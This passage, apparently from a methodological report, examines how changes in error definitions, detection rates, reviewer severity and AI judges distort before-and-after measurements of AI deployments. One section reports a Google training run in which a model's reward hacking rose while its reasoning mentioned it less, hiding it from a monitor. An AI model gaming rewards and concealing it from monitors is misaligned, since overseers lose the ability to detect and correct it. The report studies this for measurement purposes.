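The study of agents gives more reason for concern. In projects that already used an AI editor, complexity was significantly higher than expected two months before the first agent pull request, so the later 43% rise may not be entirely due to agents. Agarwal and colleagues also included only adopters that later received at least 10 agent pull requests. This excludes projects that stalled soon after adopting, while comparison projects that stalled could stay in the data.

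Early adopters at the company were already opening far more pull requests than their colleagues before they started using AI. Comparing each developer with their own past removes any constant difference like this, and adopters' output was flat in the months before adoption. However, a developer could still have changed how they worked in the same month they started using AI.

### Why the findings differ

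The clearest shared finding in the studies is that code complexity rose by 35% to 43% after projects adopted Cursor or agents. This is weaker evidence than two independent studies would provide, because the research teams overlap and used the same measuring software, matching procedure and estimator.

The results depend heavily on the choice of estimator. When He and colleagues applied the Callaway–Sant'Anna method to the Cursor data, they estimated changes of −10% in warnings (−30% to +14%) and −4% in complexity (−23% to +20%). They suggest that the method has little power because many of the groups of projects that adopted in the same month were small. But the Callaway–Sant'Anna intervals don't overlap with those from the imputation method for either outcome, so low power probably isn't the whole explanation.

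The Callaway–Sant'Anna version adjusts only for projects' characteristics before adoption, while the imputation version also adjusts for later changes, including changes in the number of lines of code, which Cursor itself affects. Imputation is more sensitive to slow drift, so it would exaggerate the effect if adopters' totals were already growing slightly faster than other projects' before adoption. He and colleagues advise caution about the quality results because they could not resolve the disagreement between the methods. The evidence that Cursor increased the amount of new code is stronger, since all three estimators showed a significant rise.

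The contrast with the Java study may be partly due to the different measures used. Complexity arises mostly inside individual functions, while design smells concern the connections between larger parts of a program. An AI tool could write convoluted functions and still keep the boundaries between those parts intact. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest this explanation but did not test it.

The projects also differed greatly. Half of the Cursor adopters had three contributors or fewer, and the Java projects averaged about six years old. The company reviewed nearly all its code, though the share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89% to 68% as AI reviewers took over. Less human review could let more faults through or leave more unnoticed.

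Older tools are a less convincing explanation for the rise in warnings and complexity. The effects were only slightly weaker for projects that adopted Cursor after it gained an agent mode, and the later study of agents found increases of a similar size. The company's developers used newer models, up to those of early 2026, and their revert rate didn't rise. But that study also differed in its measure and setting, so it can't show that better models solved the problem.

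### Studies that count rollbacks or incidents

No study published by early December 2026 appears to use staggered adoption to measure how AI coding tools affect production failures. Several 2026 studies count reverts, bugs or incidents, but they compare pieces of code or periods that may differ in ways other than AI use.

*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) examined a year of code changes at Google, which recorded who or what wrote each piece of code as developers worked. Teams reverted AI-generated C++ changes about 0.9 times as often as human-written ones, but the AI-generated changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often. Developers chose where to use AI, and AI-generated changes contained a higher share of new code. Reviewers raised 1.9 times as many objections to AI-generated changes that developers had to resolve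 before merging. The lower revert rate could reflect that extra review or a different mix of tasks.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traces bugs back to the changes that introduced them. A bug is closer to an operational error than a warning is, and tracing it assigns the fault to the right change. Human pull requests were more likely than agents' to introduce a bug, but the difference was negligible. The comparison still depends on which tasks people gave to agents.

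Selection is even stronger in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026). Meta's system approves some changes without human review, and the changes it reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. But the system accepts only changes that a separate model predicts are unlikely to cause an incident. Some automated sources of changes must also have gone 60 days without causing one. These changes would probably have caused few incidents under human review too, and Adams and colleagues do not present the difference as causal.

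The most alarming figures come from Faros, a company that sells software for monitoring engineering teams. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) relates AI adoption to about two years of data from its customers' systems. With high AI adoption, Faros reports, incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% and monthly incidents by 57.9%. If both figures described the same totals, the number of pull requests would have had to fall by more than half:

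1.579 / 3.427 = 0.46

Yet Faros also reports a 16.2% rise in the rate of merged pull requests. The figures may be averages over different teams, in which case a few teams with very few pull requests could strongly influence the ratio. The company's article *The AI code quality mirage* reports that incidents per pull request rose by only 14.5% in newer data. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI from other changes at the same companies.

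Even with complete incident records, researchers would have to decide which incidents to attribute to AI. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) recounts a dispute over failures at Amazon in March 2026. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. A comparison of AI-written and human-written code would attribute the failure to the human, but it would still be an effect of deploying the tool if the engineer would not have made the mistake without it.

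## When the definition or detection of errors changes

Reviewers at the claims office miss some wrong claims and occasionally mark a correct claim as wrong. The office's recorded error rate therefore depends on its checks as well as on its claims:

recorded rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

The true rate is the share of finished claims that contain an error. The detection rate is the share of those errors that reviewers find and log, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct claims that they log as wrong.

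Suppose there are no false alarms, and 10% of claims are really wrong in month 12:

| | True rate | Detection rate | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 10% | 41% | 4.1% |
| Month 18, if work and checks both improve | 8% | 60% | 4.8% |
| Month 18, if only the checks get worse | 10% | 30% | 3.0% |

The recorded rate rises if the model prevents a fifth of all errors while reviewers get better at finding the rest. The 3.0% that the office recorded is exactly what it would get if the model prevented no errors and reviewers found fewer of them.

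False alarms matter most when errors are rare. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a language model that marks answers, recognising 70% of the wrong ones but also rejecting 10% of the right ones. If fewer than 25% of the answers are wrong, it reports too many errors. Checking claims of which 10% are wrong, it would log

0.7 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 16%

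and more than half of the claims it logged would be correct. Even if its accuracy stayed constant, it would understate any improvement in percentage points. A real fall from 10% to 8% would appear as a fall from 16.0% to 14.8%.

### Surveillance bias in hospitals

Doctors find more cases of a complication when they look for it more closely, a problem medical researchers call surveillance bias. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, studied blood clots after surgery in 2,786 American hospitals. The quarter of hospitals that scanned least did 32 scans and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000 patients, while the quarter that scanned most did 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots. Hospitals with better quality scores took the recommended steps to prevent clots slightly more often, yet recorded more clots. Some of the correlation between scans and clots may exist because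 doctors order more scans when more of their patients seem to have clots.

Studies that scan every patient avoid that problem. A review of severe head injuries, *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, found clots in 5.5% of patients across four studies that scanned only when doctors saw a reason to. The figure was 15.1% in a study that scanned patients on day 7 and 20.7% in one that scanned them twice a week. The patients differed between these studies, but a study cited in *Surveillance or no surveillance for deep venous thrombosis* scanned a single group of trauma patients weekly, and doctors had not suspected 86% of the clots it found.

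Switching to a different set of records can increase the number of errors found, just as looking harder can. *Accuracy of efficient data methods to determine the incidence of hospital-acquired thrombosis* compared routine records with a review of 2,008 sets of case notes from four British hospitals. The hospitals' diagnosis codes identified 62% of clots and 38% of major bleeds. Local clot registers raised detection of clots to 81%, so a hospital that started using them would record about 30% more clots in the same patients.

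### How a deployment changes what gets counted

A language model can raise the detection rate by reading every file and flagging mistakes that reviewers never had time to look for. Zhu and colleagues gave better detection as the main reason recorded defects tripled at their hospital in Beijing. A model can also lower the detection rate. Reviewers may look more closely at a claim when the letter has clumsy wording or a missing paragraph, and a model can fix those problems while leaving the wrong amount in the letter.

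The definition of an error often changes too. After a deployment, the office may add a category for invented policy clauses or fabricated citations. If reviewers find such an error in 60 of 10,000 claims, the recorded error rate rises by up to 0.6 percentage points. The model may have caused some of that rise, but handlers may also have cited the wrong clause before the deployment, when the form had no box for it.

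Mistakes can also disappear from the log because people correct them earlier. Suppose supervisors used to check each decision letter and log what they corrected. Handlers now correct the model's drafts themselves, and nobody logs those corrections. The recorded rate falls even if customers receive as many wrong letters as before. The log also omits the time handlers spend on corrections. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes how such corrections can take up doctors' time, in a study of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their doctors.

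Finally, software vendors often count messages or steps where the organisation counts cases. If the office makes 300 recorded errors on 10,000 claims and each claim takes six messages, the rate is 3.0% per claim but 0.5% per message. The two rates can even move in opposite directions. Suppose a claim used to take 10 steps, each with a 1% chance of an error. The model's workflow has 20 smaller steps, each with a 0.6% chance. If errors in different steps are independent, the share of claims with at least one error goes from

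1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% to 1 − 0.994²⁰ = 11.3%

The error rate per step has fallen by 40%, but more customers get a wrong decision. The office should keep measuring errors per claim, because the customer receives a decision on the whole claim.

### Why a comparison group does not solve the problem

Suppose the true error rate stays at 10% in both the claims office and its sister office, and only the claims office's detection rate changes, falling from 41% to 30% when the model arrives. Difference-in-differences gives

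(3.0 − 4.1) − 0 = −1.1 points

although the model has prevented nothing. The two offices' earlier trends could be perfectly parallel, and an event-study plot would show a clean drop on the right date. A randomised trial has the same weakness, because randomisation does not make reviewers equally likely to notice errors in work done with and without the model.

A comparison group helps if the change in checking affects both groups. If both offices' detection rates fall by a quarter and there are no false alarms, the ratio of their recorded error rates stays the same.

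An analyst cannot tell from the records alone how much detection changed. Customer complaints have the same limitation because, as *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) explains, reports do not show how likely people are to report a real harm or a false one. Without outside information, the analyst can only give a range. *Changes-in-Changes for Ordered Choice Models with Underreporting* (2024) derives such ranges for a method related to difference-in-differences when people underreport the outcome.

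In a simple version of this calculation, the claims office can assume that its reviewers find between 40% and 60% of errors in each month. The true error rate would then be between 6.8% and 10.3% in month 12 and between 5.0% and 7.5% in month 18, so it could have fallen by up to about 5 percentage points or risen by up to 0.7. A relative fall of 27% in the detection rate, such as from 41% to 30%, would explain the whole recorded improvement.

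### Scoring old and new cases under both definitions

The simplest precaution is to freeze the definition of an error before the deployment and report any new categories separately. The old definition keeps error rates comparable over time, while the new categories capture harms it would miss. Reviewers should also record when they looked for a problem and did not find it. *Towards standardized measurement of adverse events in spine surgery* recommends this for surgical complications because the absence of a report does not mean that no complication occurred.

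If the office has already changed its definition, it can take random samples of claims from before and after the deployment and have the same reviewers score each claim under both definitions. The results might be:

| | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Claims from month 12 | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| Claims from month 18 | 3.7% | 3.0% |

The office originally compared an error rate of 4.1% under the old definition with 3.0% under the new one. Under a single definition, the rate fell by only 0.3 or 0.4 points. The rest of the 1.1-point fall came from the change in definition.

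Small samples measure the effect of a new definition more precisely than they measure the change in the work. With 1,000 independent claims from each month, the change under the old definition would have a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 points. The gap between the definitions can be estimated more precisely because both scores for a claim come from the same file, so only claims that the definitions classify differently affect it. If 7 of the 1,000 claims from month 18 are errors only under the old definition, and none are errors only under the new one, the gap is 0.7 points, plus or minus 0.5. The office can add that gap to the 3.0% it recorded on all 10,000 claims, which gives an estimated 3.7% under the old definition. The estimated change from month 12 is still −0.4 points, but its margin of error shrinks to about 0.7 points, so the interval still includes zero.

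Scoring cases twice works only if the old files contain enough evidence to judge the cases and the reviewers apply the new definition as the office did in month 18. It also can't reveal errors that reviewers miss under both definitions.

### Audits and planted errors

To estimate the detection rate, the office has to examine claims that its reviewers passed as well as those they marked wrong. Suppose reviewers logged 300 of the 10,000 claims in month 18 as wrong. Auditors re-examine those 300, mixed with a random 970 of the other 9,700. They confirm all 300 errors and find another 70 among the 970, which implies about 700 missed errors in all:

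true rate = (300 + 700) / 10,000 = 10%

detection rate = 300 / (300 + 700) = 30%

The auditors should not know which claims the reviewers had marked, because they might look less closely at a claim that a colleague had already passed. With only 970 such claims in the audit, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8.4% to 11.6%. The auditors will also miss some errors, which makes the reviewers' detection rate look too high. To measure the change in the error rate, the office also needs a similar audit of claims from before the deployment.

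Another approach is to plant known errors and count how many the checkers catch. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), between 13 and 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, a detection rate of 25% to 35%, while 75% of the physicians thought the drafts were safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the physicians sent at least one reply with an error.

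The simulation shows that errors can get through even when a doctor approves every message. It doesn't show that errors are harder to spot in AI text than in human text, because it included no drafts written by people. The claims office could test this by planting the same errors in letters written by handlers and by the model. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, though, and staff who know about the test may check more carefully than usual. The office would also have to remove every planted error before sending the letters.

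Once the office knows its detection and false-alarm rates, it can solve the identity for the true rate, a correction that statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (recorded rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the denominator is small, the correction magnifies any mistake in the other figures. It is also risky to correct results from one kind of work using the checkers' accuracy on another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested this on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. A third model, acting as the judge, scored Gemma 3 as 12.7 points less accurate, because the judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3 than for Qwen 2.5. Correcting both scores with the same detection and false-alarm rates widened this false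 gap to 33.0 points.

Using separate rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A method that relied more on human-marked answers correctly identified which model was ahead but overstated its lead, at 14.9 points. The judge in this case was unusually poor, and the distortions were much smaller on mathematics questions. But an office that uses a language model to check claims faces the same risk if it measures the checker's accuracy only on letters written by people.

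### Reporting near misses separately

Near misses are mistakes that somebody catches before the work is finished. Reporting them alone, or adding them to operational errors, can hide a change in how many errors reach customers. Suppose handlers make 100 mistakes a month before the deployment, of which supervisors catch 70 and the other 30 reach customers. After the deployment, handlers make 90 mistakes a month, of which supervisors catch 45 and the other 45 reach customers. Near misses fell by 36%, but errors that reach customers rose by 50%.

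The same ambiguity affects the 33% fall in near misses at Amazon Pharmacy. A separate count of mistakes discovered by patients or in later checks would help resolve it, as long as patients did not become more or less likely to report them.

Counts of serious outcomes that are hard to overlook depend less on how closely people look. According to the review of head injuries, routine scanning finds more clots in the legs but does not reduce the number that travel to the lungs. A claims office might similarly track court rulings against it. Such events are rare and slow to appear, so they can support a measure based on reviewers' checks but seldom replace it.

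### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

AI companies also publish error rates from production traffic, meaning the conversations that real users have with a deployed model. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. The measure was the share of responses that did not fully comply with OpenAI's own written guidelines, which it calls taxonomies. OpenAI compared the update with the August version of GPT-5 in production and on automated tests, and with the older GPT-4o in ratings by clinicians:

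| Topic | Fall in non-compliant responses, production traffic | Compliance on hard automated tests, August to October | Fall in undesired responses on hard cases, clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

The updated model probably followed the guidelines better, since all three kinds of evidence show an improvement. The size of the improvement is much less certain, and none of the figures measures whether users came to less harm. OpenAI also used the taxonomies to train the model, so compliance partly measures how well that training worked. Clinicians provide a more independent check, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

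The production figures also depend on how OpenAI finds sensitive conversations. It estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and acknowledges that its system must accept some false positives to find a useful share of them. Suppose 5 of 10,000 messages are sensitive, and a detector finds 4 of them and wrongly flags 10 others. If the model responds badly to 20% of the sensitive messages and to none of the others, the rate of bad responses among flagged messages is 0.8 / 14 = 5.7%. If a looser detector finds the same 4 but wrongly flags 20 others, the rate falls by 42%, to 0.8 / 24 = 3.3%, even though the model has not changed.

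OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the same detector and graders for both measurements. It also doesn't give the starting rates, so a 65% fall could mean from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%. The rate also depends on whether it is a share of users or of messages. Each week, 0.15% of users have conversations that show signs of suicidal planning or intent, while 0.05% of messages contain a broader set of signs. OpenAI warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its taxonomies and methods will change.

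Other parts of the product changed around the same time. Willison (2025) quotes the head of ChatGPT announcing in September that OpenAI had begun testing a system that sends sensitive messages to a different model. OpenAI attributes the 65% fall for suicide and self-harm to both new safeguards and the improved model, so it is not the effect of the model update alone.

The automated tests have a different bias. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built them around cases its existing models did not yet handle well. A test made from one model's failures tends to favour any other model, even one that is no better overall, because the other model will fail on different cases. The rise from 27% to 92% therefore probably overstates the improvement in ordinary use, and OpenAI cautions that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic.

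Clinicians could provide a better estimate by scoring random samples of responses from August and October under the same error taxonomy, without knowing which version produced each response. The samples should include conversations that the detector did not flag.

### A similar effect in model training

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a comparable gap between what a monitor could see and what a model did, in a small training run unrelated to any production model. Training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, and Google looked for reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. In the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%.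 The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Treating a mention in the reasoning as detection, the detection rate fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the signs in the solutions suggest, the number that a monitor could find by reading the reasoning would have changed by a factor of

1.26 × 63.6 / 88.8 = 0.90

The monitor would have recorded a 10% fall while hacking increased. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, which supports Google's explanation that the pressure caused the decline.

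A bonus for low recorded error rates creates a similar incentive for office staff, although offices don't train them this way. Handlers and reviewers can earn the bonus by making fewer mistakes or by logging fewer of them.

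## When the reviewers change or their standards drift

Two conscientious reviewers can apply the same written definition of an error and still log different error rates. Suppose the claims office has two reviewers, Ruth and Sam. When both check the same claims, Ruth marks 4.5% of them as wrong and Sam marks 2.5%. This difference is called rater severity, meaning how harshly one reviewer scores compared with another on the same work. Ruth checks 80% of the claims in month 12 but only 25% in month 18, and Sam checks the rest. If the quality of the claims hasn't changed at all, the office records

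month 12: 0.80 × 4.5 + 0.20 × 2.5 = 4.1%

month 18: 0.25 × 4.5 + 0.75 × 2.5 = 3.0%

The change in the rota alone accounts for all of the office's recorded improvement. The same could happen in trials that count errors from physicians' ratings, as studies in Kenya and Nigeria do.

### Separating the reviewer from the work

*Reliability of AI Agents* expresses a score as the sum of three parts:

y_irt = θ_t + γ_r + e_irt

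Here y_irt is the score that reviewer r gives case i in period t. θ_t is the state of the system in that period, γ_r is the reviewer's severity, and e_irt is noise, including how difficult the case happened to be. If reviewer r scores a share s_rt of the cases, the average score changes between periods t and t′ by

(θ_t′ − θ_t) + Σ_r (s_rt′ − s_rt) γ_r + noise

The middle term is the spurious change, which is the sum of each reviewer's change in share times that reviewer's severity γ. If Sam's severity is 0, Ruth's is +2.0 points, and Ruth's share falls from 0.80 to 0.25, the term is (0.25 − 0.80) × 2.0 = −1.1 points. A strict reviewer has a positive γ when the score counts errors and a negative γ when it measures quality. Checking more claims reduces the noise but not the spurious change.

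The office can estimate severity if reviewers overlap. When Ruth and Sam score randomly assigned claims from the same month, θ_t is the same for both, so the difference between their averages estimates the difference in severity. If a reviewer scores claims in two months and keeps the same standards, the change in that reviewer's average estimates how much the work changed. If Ruth overlaps with Sam in March and Sam overlaps with Tess in June, the office can compare Ruth with Tess by adding the two differences in severity.

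The method fails if the office replaces all its reviewers on the day the model arrives, because no reviewer will have scored both the old work and the new. It also gives a wrong estimate if senior reviewers get the hardest claims, because those claims would make them seem stricter than they are.

### An AI interviewer and its reviewers

In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito apply this method to the AI interviewer whose three updates they compared. It interviews job candidates by video for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers watched 2,611 recordings of real interviews from March to August 2026, in 14 batches. They scored nine aspects of each interview, such as response delays and audio quality, and the study averages these scores into one index. Reviewer A scored part of every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored roughly half of each later batch,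 and a third reviewer scored part of one batch.

Within the same batches, B's index scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below A's. The batch an interview came from explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores. Adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%.

B's arrival almost completely hid the agent's improvement. The raw index rose by 0.002 standard deviations a month, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the index adjusted for reviewers rose by 0.102 a month. Between 9 May and 10 August, B's share of the scoring went from nothing to 43%, which lowered the raw average by

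0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34 standard deviations

Over the same period, the adjusted index rose by 0.48, so the raw index rose by only 0.13 after rounding. A's scores, which need no adjustment for B, rose by 0.124 a month, so the adjustment did not produce the improvement.

Critical failures, such as a dropped session or sound badly out of sync with the picture, followed a different pattern. After adjustment and smoothing, their rate rose from 2.8% in late March to a peak of 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5% by 10 August, so a single trend line would miss the peak.

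### Why one correction per reviewer is not enough

B scored response delays 1.40 standard deviations lower than A did, but conversation structure only 0.13 lower. The reviewers mostly agreed on whether something had happened, such as the video freezing, and disagreed on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long.

If the firm corrected all of B's scores by 0.79 standard deviations, it would correct delays too little and conversation structure too much. With B scoring 43% of interviews, delays would still look 0.26 standard deviations worse than on A's scale and conversation structure would look 0.28 better, so engineers might work on the wrong problem.

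B was also more lenient about critical failures, flagging them 2.2 percentage points less often than A in the same batches. The new roster therefore made the fall in critical failures look larger but hid the improvement in the index. The raw critical-failure rate fell by 1.16 points a month, while the adjusted rate fell by 0.78, with an interval that included zero.

For graded scores, analysts often use a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the severity of reviewers and the difficulty of each aspect on one scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) gives it as

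log [P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = θ_i − ρ_r − δ_d − τ_c

θ_i is the quality of the work, ρ_r is the reviewer's severity, δ_d is how hard it is to score well on aspect d, and τ_c is how hard it is to move up from score c. This version gives each reviewer one severity for all aspects, so it would miss B's particular strictness about delays. The analyst can add a separate severity for each combination of reviewer and aspect, or analyse each aspect separately, as Zhang and Esposito did.

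Severity can also change over time. B scored lower than A on the index in all nine batches they shared, but the gap varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, a wider range than chance would easily explain. For critical failures, the gap shrank from 7.2 points in late May to about zero in August. So a constant correction is a reasonable approximation for the index over several months, but doubtful for critical failures. The peak in early May doesn't depend much on the correction, because B had not yet joined.

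### What the interview study could not identify

Overlap reveals differences between reviewers, but not a drift they share. If A and B had both become more lenient at the same rate, their scores would have looked the same as if the agent had improved. Zhang and Esposito have to assume this didn't happen. They also can't adjust for changes in who was interviewed, because the recordings don't include information about the job or the candidate. The firm's other records show that software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. Some critical failures may also have been faults in the recording system rather than the interview.

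Support tickets provide evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewers. From May to September 2026, tickets about interviews rose by about 4% a month, an increase that could be due to chance, while tickets about technical issues, which the same users file through the same system, rose by about 15%. Interview tickets therefore fell by about 10% a month relative to technical tickets. This comparison depends on technical tickets being a good guide to how interview tickets would otherwise have grown. Dividing interview tickets by the estimated number of interviews also gives a fall, of 7% a month. But people may have become more or less likely to complain, so Zhang and Esposito treat the tickets as evidence of the direction of change, not its exact size.

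The scores and tickets don't show whether the evaluation programme improved the agent, because the firm evaluated the agent throughout and had no period or group without evaluation for comparison.

Zhang and Esposito also estimate how long an evaluation stays useful if the firm stops evaluating and makes no logged changes. Uncertainty about the agent's state after h weeks has variance

P + q × h

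P is the variance just after the last batch, and q is the variance added each week by movement that the change log doesn't explain. For the index, q is 0.086² = 0.0074, and the published forecasts imply that P is about 0.003. The largest change around any software release was 0.20 standard deviations. The uncertainty reaches that size when

0.003 + 0.0074 × h = 0.20²

which gives h = 5 weeks. After that, the firm could no longer tell whether a change as large as its biggest release had occurred.

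Given the 95% interval for q, this horizon could be between 1 and 21 weeks. Most of the unexplained movement was a single jump in late May, and without it the estimate of q is zero. Five weeks is therefore a rough figure for one agent over one summer, and other firms would need to estimate their own. The unexplained movement could also include drift in the reviewers' shared standards.

### How one reviewer's standards change

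Reviewer drift can mean that different people do the reviewing or that the same person's standard changes, for example because of fatigue. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three native speakers of Setswana label the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in seven batches. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two of them also became more likely to give the same label several times in a row.

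Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three annotators labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 on those they labelled more than a day apart. The delay itself may not be the cause, because later batches took longer and coincided with tests and deadlines at the annotators' university, and people who label a tweet in the same minute may be working side by side. The study shows that standards became less consistent, but not whether they became stricter or more lenient.

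Reviewers also tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Taking a majority vote made the results slightly worse because each student was more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to spot it. If three reviewers each have a 48.9% chance of spotting a cancerous cell and their mistakes are independent, the majority spots it 48.4% of the time.

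The prevalence effect can exaggerate the benefit of a model that works. Suppose the model halves the claims office's true error rate from 10% to 5%. With fewer errors to find, reviewers become less alert, and their detection rate falls from 41% to 33%. The recorded error rate then falls from 4.1% to 1.65%, a 60% reduction, while the true rate fell by 50%.

Seeing the model's answer can also change a reviewer's answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled the themes of conversation excerpts. In the main set of excerpts, majority votes matched 40% of GPT-4's labels when the crowdworkers saw no suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw those labels first, depending on how the screen presented them.

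Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 using each group's majority votes as the correct answers. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both wrong and missed labels, averaged 0.47 against the unassisted votes and 0.79 against votes from people who had seen its suggestions as text, although GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases. The themes left a lot of room for interpretation, so the effect may be smaller when a reviewer checks something definite, such as whether a payment went to the right person.

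Expertise reduces this anchoring but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. All the readers began with the ten correct suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the anchoring.

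*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that trust grows over months. The study followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. With the reviews ordered by the reviewer's experience, approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. The last tenth may come mostly from the busiest reviewers, so it is safer to compare each person's earlier and later reviews. In that comparison, approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%.

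Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about all code. But the AI agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their code would be reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no independent measure of code quality, so they can't rule this out.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) manipulated trust directly, although the reviewer was an AI model. It checked figures in short briefs that another model had drafted from company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures. It passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate.

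Lijo also gives a mathematical model of why misplaced trust lets errors through. Suppose a share q of drafts contain an error, and the chance of still missing it after V minutes of checking is e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. A reviewer who knows q stops when further checking is no longer worth the time, which happens when the share of drafts with an undetected error, q × e^(−V/κ), has fallen to some level q†. If the reviewer believes that the error rate is only q/m, they stop when

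(q/m) × e^(−V/κ) = q†

The share of drafts that actually leave review with an error is then m × q†. A reviewer who underestimates the error rate tenfold lets through ten times as many errors, as long as they still check at all.

### AI judges are reviewers too

Many organisations now use an AI judge, a language model that scores other work. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient model scored the essays 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest scored them 189 points below. Yet all 12 models' scores had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation, so an organisation that chooses a judge by its correlation with human scores won't learn how severe it is.

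Switching to a new version of a model judge amounts to changing reviewers. Severity shifted by more than chance would explain in all five version changes that Sunkavalli tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between terms would have recorded a 133-point decline even if its students wrote equally well in both terms. Averaging several scores from the same judge makes the result more stable but doesn't remove this bias.

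Correcting each version's scores against human scores on 100 essays removed the false decline on average, with a margin of about 13 points for any single correction. But one correction per judge does not always work, because a judge's harshness can vary with the quality of the essay. In two of four sets of English essays, the judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, and in another set they were harsher on weak essays. Corrected scores can still lead to wrong decisions. With a pass mark of 600, one strict judge failed 56% of all the Brazilian essays even though their human scores were high enough to pass. After correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

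These problems occur in hate-speech ratings as well as essays. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) found that nine language models differed from human raters in severity and in how they used the scale. Question order also affected the models differently.

An AI judge may also favour text like its own. If the same model drafts the claims office's letters and later judges them, this is a serious problem for a before-and-after comparison, because the bias begins on the day of deployment. A higher score alone doesn't prove bias, since the model's letters may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores for its own text with independent "gold" judgments of the same text.

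The claims office could make this comparison for both kinds of letter. Suppose people and the judge both find errors in 4% of the letters handlers wrote. Of the letters the model drafted, people find errors in 3% and the judge in 2%. The judge's results would then show that the model halved the error rate, while people's results would show a reduction of a quarter.

Hiding the source may help. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that judges stopped favouring their own selections when they couldn't see who had made each one. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. The experiments used selections to avoid differences in writing style, so a judge might still recognise its own style in an unlabelled letter.

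### A workable protocol

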